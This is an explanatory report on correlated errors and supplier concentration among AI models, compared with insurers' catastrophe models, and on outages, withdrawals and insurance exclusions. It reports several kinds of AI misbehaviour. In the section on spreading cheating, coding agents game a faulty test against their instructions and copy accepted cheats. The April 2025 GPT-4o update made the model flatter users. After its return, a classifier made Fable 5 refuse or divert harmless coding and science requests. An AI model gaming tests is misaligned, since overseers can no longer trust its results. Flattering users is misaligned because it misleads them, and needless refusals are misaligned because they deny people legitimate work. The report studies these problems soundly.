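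About a third of the businesses that pay for AI pay both leading suppliers, whereas only 13% of Bermuda's large insurers used both AIR and RMS in 2024. But Kharazian suggests engineers may prefer one supplier's product and the sales team another's. In that case the company isn't using either product to check the other, and it is exposed to both suppliers' errors.

Surveys of larger companies disagree about which AI supplier is ahead, but they show a concentrated market. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, reports that OpenAI received about 56% of spending on AI models at the companies of 100 executives surveyed. AIgazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* instead puts Anthropic first in 2025, with 40% of enterprise use, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google with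 21%, for a total of 88%. The executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected the same three companies to take 89% of spending in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

All these figures may understate how much businesses depend on the leading suppliers. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool built on OpenAI's model pays the toolmaker, so it may not be counted as an OpenAI customer.

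Market shares also change faster in AI than they did in insurance. The share of businesses paying Anthropic quadrupled in a year, while RMS's share of Bermuda's large insurers took 13 years to fall from 94% to 50%.

### The same wrong answer

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than several noisier, independent judgements would. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2022 that shared data and foundation models could lead to the same people being rejected everywhere. Their follow-up study of nine commercial AI systems found that all nine failed or succeeded together more often than expected, according to Stanford HAI's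 *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, using their multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

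| Leaderboard | AI models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The HELM questions have three wrong options, so two AI models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so agreement by chance is much rarer. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance on HELM, and every pair did on Hugging Face.

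More accurate AI models were more alike, even when different companies had made them. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a pair's agreement from the accuracy of each AI model and whether they share a maker. Take two AI models on HELM that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. If different companies made them, the predicted agreement is

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737, or about 74%.

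The predicted agreement is 76% if the same company made both models. A buyer who switches to another company's equally accurate model would lower it by only two percentage points. The maker mattered more on Hugging Face, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared basic design another 7.6.

Models from different companies can also be near-copies. A Google model and one from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. An insurer that licenses both the AIR and RMS catastrophe models at least knows that separate teams built them.

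### Why 60% agreement is not a correlation of 0.6

The 60% is how often two AI models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten questions, and at 60% agreement they will give the same wrong answer on about six. If they are wrong on exactly the same 100 questions, they will give the same wrong answer on 60. The correlation between one model being wrong and the other being wrong is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

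Chance also accounts for part of the 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the HELM result is

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40,

and the Hugging Face result is 0.34. Neither figure belongs in the formula for the effective number of independent estimates, which needs a correlation between errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, three models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

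But part of that correlation arises because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and all three AI models face the same outcome. Suppose three people each forecast a coin toss by picking a random number between 20% and 80%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.89 because the same coin toss enters every error. A correlation of 0.8 between forecasting errors therefore doesn't show that the AI models share a flaw. Some of the questions may also have been in their training data.

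### Hard questions and tempting answers

Two AI models can be wrong together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose both are wrong on 2% of easy questions and 38% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Each is then wrong on 20% of the test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of it. If they are independent only among questions of the same difficulty, both are wrong on

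(0.02² + 0.38²) / 2 = 7.2%.

Joint errors are 80% more common than the overall scores suggest, although neither AI model has learned anything from the other's mistakes.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards. It estimated each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, then measured the agreement between models that these did not explain. The excess agreement shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the 2021 analysis of monoculture.

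That doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates come from the AI models' own answers. If every AI model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which surely have much in common, the excess agreement vanished, then reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data can't show whether there is a monoculture. On Hugging Face, with its wider range of developers, some excess agreement remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the AI models.

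The cause of shared mistakes matters less to businesses that rely on AI than to researchers. If two hospitals' AI tools misread the same difficult documents, both hospitals have the problem at the same time, whether the cause is the documents or the training. The cause matters more when the hospitals look for a remedy. Switching suppliers could remove a flaw specific to the old supplier's model, but would do little about documents that are hard for every AI model.

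In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to identify suppliers that really differ. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 AI models to open-ended prompts and ran them through file compression software, which shrinks text by finding repeated patterns. If the software shrinks two AI models' responses much better together than separately, the responses share patterns. They then tested the AI models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored each pair for shared wrong answers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

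The score averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar, a drop of 48%. Similarity of meaning barely predicted the score. Tieman and Markou allowed for wrong options that all AI models tend to choose, but their chance level doesn't allow for questions that are hard for all of them, so both scores may be too high. The gap between the scores is more reliable because every pair answered the same questions. It suggests that choosing AI models carefully can remove a good part of the shared error, though the study didn't test whether dissimilar models work better together.

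### When a second AI model helps

A company with several AI models can let them vote, or choose which one to trust on each question. Neither method can give the right answer if every AI model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the correlation between pairs doesn't show how often that happens. Here are two sets of three AI models, A, B and C, each tested on four questions:

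| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the first set | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Wrong in the second set | A and B | A and C | B and C | None |

In both sets, each AI model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. A majority vote gets three questions right in the first set but only one in the second. Someone who knew which AI model to trust on each question could still get all four right in the second set.

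The study tested 67 AI models from 21 companies. In June 2026 it reported that every model had failed the same 17 of 330 maths questions. In September its website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), corrected that number to zero. Sixteen of the 17 questions had grading faults, such as reference answers that no response could match, and in the other case an answer had been cut short. The corrected results for advanced science and competition programming also include no question that every model failed.

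It is encouraging that none of the 330 questions defeated all 67 models, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%. A market that gets nearly all its AI from three companies also doesn't have 67 chances to get a right answer. And because the best model scored 98.8% in maths, even a perfect method of choosing among all 67 would have gained only 1.2 points.

The correction also gives reason for caution about the other studies. If a test's answer key is wrong, AI models that answer correctly are marked wrong and seem to share a mistake. Suppose two accurate AI models are both truly wrong on 30 questions and give the same wrong answer on 15 of them. Add 20 questions with faulty keys that both answer correctly, and they seem to agree on 35 of 50 errors, or 70% instead of 50%. For two weaker AI models that are both wrong on 300 questions and agree on 150, the same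 20 questions raise the figure only to 53%. Faulty questions could therefore explain some of the extra similarity that Kim and colleagues found among accurate AI models.

Combining AI models' answers by vote has had mixed results. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the best model scored 90.0%. A vote among the top three did no better, and a vote among the top five or seven scored 91.1%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, well below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest model the same weight as the best.

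Software has shown larger gains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures by two-thirds, from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, mixing AI models made programs more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models' errors had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts. Adding another capable model from the same family may help little, as *Don’t Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also warns.

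Suppliers can make different choices and still overlook the same things. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the brands that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products recommend to shoppers. The two lists had an overlap of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ways the products failed overlapped by 95.1%, mostly because neither had found the missing brand at all. A shopper who asks both gets more suggestions but still won't hear about the missing brands. Insurers had the same problem with floods in Thailand, which all the vendors' catastrophe models largely left out.

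Agreement between AI models can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Suppose two AI tools each decide correctly whether a policy covers a claim 90% of the time. When they agree, both are wrong in 1.2% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 6.0% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules. Using one AI model to grade another is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some especially overrated those from their own company.

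The same study simulated how shared judgement affects job applicants. Up to 20 employers each interviewed the applicants they ranked in the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have had no interviews. When each employer used a different AI model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. When the employers competed to hire people, they chose the best applicants most often if they used only the latest AI models from five companies. These were more alike than AI models picked at random, but also more accurate. This matches the earlier result for catastrophe models, where adding a much worse vendor for variety can do more harm than good.

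### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

The AI models discussed so far had no contact with one another. AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, often work in teams and read each other's work, so a failure can also pass from one agent to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this contagion in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

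Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected.

The experiments show both correlated error and contagion. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid added a sentence explaining that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated. These agents had no contact with each other, but they ran on the same OpenAI model, read the same sentence and went wrong in the same way, as insurers do when they all use one vendor's storm rates.

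Agents were also more likely to cheat when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' programs, and Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheats in the record to 96% with one. For an older OpenAI model, the share rose from 9% to 86%.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. Early warnings worked better. In networks of 256 agents where each could see six neighbours' code, one planted cheater led 30% of agents to cheat within a few rounds, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

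Every agent in the networks followed the rules on a second problem. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

The choice of supplier made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team that mixed it with OpenAI's models might therefore limit the spread of cheating, but Vaid tested only networks that ran on a single OpenAI model. Another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a buyer can't assume that one company's models will always resist copying them.

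The agents in these experiments worked in shared teams and had a common record to read, which agents at two unconnected companies would not have. Cheating could spread between companies this way only if their agents shared a channel, such as a public code library, but correlated errors can occur without one.

### Days instead of decades

AI users have a large advantage over insurers because they can often find out quickly whether an answer was wrong. By the earlier calculation, an insurer needs about 1,500 years of records to tell a 1% yearly chance of a large loss from a 0.5% one. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI tool misreads 1% of its documents or 0.5%. The same calculation applies, but each observation is a document rather than a year, so the hospital needs about 1,500 documents, which its staff could check in five days at 300 a day.

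AI companies get feedback on a similar scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test with 731 programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the test for faults. The grading errors in the 67-model study became known about three months after the study appeared. RMS's five-year hurricane rates, by contrast, were still disputed after the five years had passed.

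Speed helps only if somebody checks the answers against the correct ones, and for some uses the correct answer is learned late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan its AI tool approved will be repaid. An employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Some failures also occur only in rare conditions. If an AI model fails only in a financial crisis, millions of answers in ordinary conditions provide little evidence of the problem, which is almost as hard to detect in advance as a flaw in a hurricane model that only a category 5 storm would reveal. The evidence users have gathered also loses some of its value when the supplier replaces the AI model, and suppliers do this far more often than vendors rebuild their hurricane software.

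## What happens when a shared AI model changes or is withdrawn

A supplier can change how an AI model behaves after a business has spent months testing it. The service can also fail for a few hours, or a government can make the supplier withdraw the model. Each of these happened between April 2025 and July 2026, and each time many customers had the same problem at once through no fault of their own.

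### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, one of the AI models in ChatGPT, and its answers began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and adjusting the models to produce higher-scoring answers. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

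Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main measure has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main measure has only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which flattery tends to raise, and none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the answers were slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

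OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Not all of them would have used GPT-4o in those few days, but everyone who did was exposed to the same fault.

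OpenAI expected the update to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce it. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to block a release if the model behaves badly. Its account covers people who used ChatGPT directly, so it is weaker evidence about companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models.

### When the service stops

Users notice an outage much sooner than they notice a wrong answer. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot that offers models from several companies. On 17 June 2026, most of Copilot's frontier chat models became unavailable in every region for about 70 minutes. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) attributes the outage to an invalid configuration change at GitHub itself. The fault came at a quiet time of day, and customers could still use the few models that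 remained available.

A month later, on 16 July, a fault at another company affected Copilot for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 1.4% of the time on average and 30.85% of the time at worst. If requests arrived at a steady rate, the number of failures was the same as in a complete outage of

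271 minutes × 0.014 = 3.8 minutes.

Users could avoid the July problem by choosing another AI model, even one that tends to make the same mistakes as Fable 5. A second supplier therefore protects a business better against outages than against wrong answers, provided the two services' outages are independent.

Using two AI model suppliers may not protect a business from outages if it reaches both through one platform. Suppose each supplier is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if the platform is itself down 0.1% of the time, the business will lose access to both for about nine hours a year. Insurers that use Verisk's or Moody's platform run the same risk, although an hour without hurricane estimates rarely matters to them.

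### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and disabled both models for everyone the same day. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

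The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and on the large cloud platforms soon afterwards.

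Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had something to fall back on. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day and kept the older Claude models. At the software company Cosmic, some customers' automated work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model for general use. The Next Web reported that developers went back to Opus or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. The Copilot fault also made most of the remaining frontier models unavailable for 70 minutes on 17 June.

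The greatest loss was probably in computer security. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the ban because it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers could make full use of similar AI. Some companies still had an alternative in GPT-5.5, which had performed about as well as an earlier version of Mythos on the same offensive hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

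The research firm Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Business customers of Copilot also had to turn Fable 5 on before their staff could use it, so many had probably not started. The withdrawal was therefore a mild test, and the same order a year after release would have affected many more finished products. Despite the limited impact, Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised companies to list every process that used either model, starting with the most important and most automated.

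Some effects outlasted the withdrawal. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* warned customers that any work Cosmic had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there unless they switched it back. A customer who missed the notice would have kept using the weaker model without knowing it.

### The same name, different behaviour

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. When a request is flagged, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

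Suppose Fable 5 fails on 10% of coding requests and Opus 4.8 fails on 20%. If the classifier diverts 5% of a company's requests to Opus 4.8, the company's failure rate rises from 10% to 10.5%, and it may not notice. A security team with 40% of its requests diverted would have a failure rate of 14%. Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmless requests the classifier diverts, so customers would have to measure the effect on their own work.

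Some users complained within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes reports of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter limits on coding. A writer at the law firm Steptoe had seen Fable 5 refuse ordinary patent questions because they involved drugs, and found it "even touchier" after its return. These are individual complaints, but they are consistent with Anthropic's account that the new classifier would block harmless coding work more often.

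Copilot lists AI models by version, so a developer can keep using Opus 4.7 after Opus 4.8 comes out. That gives some protection against a change in behaviour, but the return of Fable 5 shows that a supplier can still alter customers' results by changing the safeguards around a model while keeping the same version number.

### What it takes to switch

Changing the name of the AI model in software can take minutes, but checking that the software still works takes longer. A company may have spent weeks refining its prompts (the written instructions it gives the model), and another model may respond to them differently. A replacement agent may also use a database or payment system differently. Gartner therefore advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback, and to pause any work for which lower quality or changes in safety behaviour would be unacceptable.

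Two AI models with the same score can fail on different cases. Suppose the old model and its replacement each misread 50 of a company's 1,000 test documents. If they share 40 errors, the switch fixes ten and creates ten new ones. If they share only ten, it fixes 40 and creates 40 new ones, all in documents where staff had learned to trust the model's reading. A replacement that shares more of the old model's errors is therefore easier to adopt, but it protects the company less against shared mistakes.

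The computing cost of a general test is modest. Running a broad set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). But a hospital that has to switch models also needs to know how the replacement handles the hospital's own records, and its staff have to check the replacement's answers.

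Legal terms can also make it hard to switch models. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but keeps none from the other Claude models in Copilot. A law firm that has promised its clients that no supplier will store their documents would break that promise by switching to Fable 5. Gartner says that most companies' contracts with AI suppliers do not provide for a government suspension, so it may be unclear who bears the cost.

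For the hardest work, there may be no equivalent model to switch to. Gartner expected some of that work to go back to people. That is easier in the first year of using an AI tool than in the tenth, when fewer staff may remember how to do the job. The same concern applies to underwriters who have always worked with catastrophe models.

### Where a substitute can come from

Most large companies already use several AI suppliers. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites Andreessen Horowitz's finding that 81% of the enterprises it studied run three or more families of AI model. But a company that uses one model for coding and another for customer service may not have tested either in the other's job.

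Smaller businesses have fewer alternatives in place. In Ramp's index for April, up to 18.4% of businesses paid Anthropic but not OpenAI, about half of Anthropic's customers there. If all of Anthropic's models had gone offline instead of two, those businesses would have needed another supplier, though some may already have been paying Google or using a free product.

Makers of specialised software can do some of the work of replacing a model for their customers. Harvey, a tool for lawyers, runs a mix of AI models, according to Steptoe. If one is withdrawn, Harvey's maker can test and install a replacement once for all the law firms it serves, but a poor choice would affect all of them.

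A rival may face restrictions at the same time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), published the day Fable 5 returned, reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 more widely until later in July, so during the withdrawal most of Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI's older models but not to its newest.

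Open-weight models are harder to withdraw. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, notes that neither the developer nor a government can easily control access after that. A downloaded copy also stays the same, much like a catastrophe model held in escrow for a bond, so its faults remain unless the user fixes them.

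Gordon reports that in June the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight V4 performed about as well as leading American models from February and March, and that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's test scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public. By that estimate, a company that lost its closed model in December and switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro would go back to roughly September's level of performance on those tests. The loss would matter more for finding software flaws before attackers do than for summarising documents, where it would be small.

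Switching can even lower the bill. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. The table shows the cost of 100 million tokens of output, excluding tests and new staff.

| AI model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.48 | $348 |

A cheaper model saves less if it needs more attempts or more human checking. At $50 an hour, 93 hours of extra checking would cancel out the whole cost difference between Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

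### Models that outsiders cannot test

A company can't prepare a substitute model if it isn't allowed to test it. Two days before the withdrawal, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report on a related problem for insurers. Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, calls restricted-distribution models a fourth category of frontier AI model, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. The example was Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April.

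Gallagher Re was concerned that insurers would have to cover businesses that use such a model without independent evidence of how it fails. Pocock said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, reports that Pocock expected insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty, as they do when they add a loading to a catastrophe model's estimate. They might also treat a supplier's size and brand as signs of safety, which would lead more customers to the same few suppliers.

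The uncertainty matters more when customers share an AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses and its estimate of each one's yearly AI losses has a typical error of $5,000. If the businesses use different AI models and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the average is

$5,000 / √100 = $500.

If all 100 insured businesses use the same AI model and the insurer has misjudged it, the error in the average stays at $5,000. Gallagher Re says current tests do not measure whether failures would occur at many insured businesses at once. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re argues that insurers need wider independent access.

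### Notice, old versions and advance tests

RMS's version 11 doubled some of its customers' loss estimates in 2011. Those customers still had a much easier time than Anthropic's did in June 2026, because they knew the update was coming and could put off using it.

| Change | Notice | Access to the old version | Could users measure the change first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS version 11, 2011 | Methods from spring 2010, wind figures about three months ahead | Yes, and many companies take a year or two to adopt higher estimates | Yes, by running the same policies through both versions |
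| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | Only after OpenAI reversed the update | No, except for a small test group |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | None for 19 days, except for some Mythos 5 users | No, but they could have tested a substitute |
| Fable 5's new classifier, July 2026 | One day | No | No |
| Copilot retirements, September 2026 | One month | No, with one exception | Yes, by trying the suggested replacement |

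The last row shows that AI companies can also give notice. On 31 July GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six AI models from Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. For five of the six, the replacement was a newer model from the same maker. The retiring models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GitHub had listed in June as unaffected by the withdrawal. A company that had chosen it as a fallback had a month to choose and test another, unless it had one of the individual annual subscriptions that GitHub exempted.

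A month is enough time to run a thousand documents through both models, but it may not be enough for a hospital that has to retrain staff or get approval from a committee. Insurers had longer, but some of them kept relying on estimates that RMS no longer believed. OpenAI's customers had no warning, but OpenAI withdrew the faulty version of GPT-4o within a week.

Customers can detect unannounced changes by running the same test questions every night. Suppose an AI tool normally gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, with random variation of about seven either way. If it gets 80 wrong one night, something has almost certainly changed, and the customer can investigate the next morning. The test can only detect faults that its questions cover, and OpenAI's own tests in April 2025 did not cover flattery.

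## How insurers and supervisors treat reliance on a few AI models

A fault in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and many of them would claim on their insurance. Insurers have mostly responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies and selling small amounts of separate cover. Financial supervisors have warned about shared AI models, and the EU and Britain can supervise technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. But the EU's first list of these companies did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

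### Standard exclusions from Verisk

AIR's owner, Verisk, also owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. In July 2025 ISO published forms that remove generative AI from liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest form excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising out of generative AI. The definition covers any system that learns from data and can create content such as text, images or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents.

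Even a small use of AI can trigger the broadest form. Suppose a contractor uses AI only for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse to pay, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 58% were already in force. These records are regulatory filings, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. That may not become clear until businesses renew their policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

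Some insurers have written their own broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely contain it, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. AIG asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

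Shared wording can itself cause a correlated error. Suppose 100 insurers adopt ISO's form and charge nothing for AI claims. If a court then decides that the exclusion applies only when AI was the main cause of an injury, all 100 owe money for claims they never priced. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) list such rulings among the ways AI losses could build up across many policies. They add that unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

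### The cover that remains

Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, but some may cover AI losses anyway. For example, if a logistics company's AI platform fails and halts deliveries, its cyber or property insurance might cover the disruption, according to the law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). Insurers call this silent cover. They usually haven't charged for it because they never decided whether to accept the risk.

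Trout and colleagues believe that most of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, meaning policies that weren't written with AI in mind but may cover losses it causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if businesses bought separate AI insurance instead. But insurers had a similar problem after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when some found they might have to pay claims under property policies written without cyberattacks in mind.

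A small market for dedicated AI insurance has developed. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed performance guarantees for AI models since 2018, and specialists such as Armilla and Testudo sell liability cover. Testudo told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour, and that the price depends partly on which company supplies the customer's base AI model. An insurer that records the supplier for every customer can at least see how many of its policies depend on the same one.

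Most of this insurance covers isolated mistakes. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers control the risk of a shared failure by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding large outages at AI suppliers. A business may therefore be able to insure against its AI tool giving a customer bad advice, but not against a large outage at the supplier that also stops its competitors' tools.

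The supplier may not be able to pay either. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a maximum. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which resolved a single dispute.

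### Why a shared AI model is hard to insure

Suppose an insurer sells AI cover to 500 businesses. Each policy pays up to $10 million, and each business has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer would pay an average of $50 million a year.

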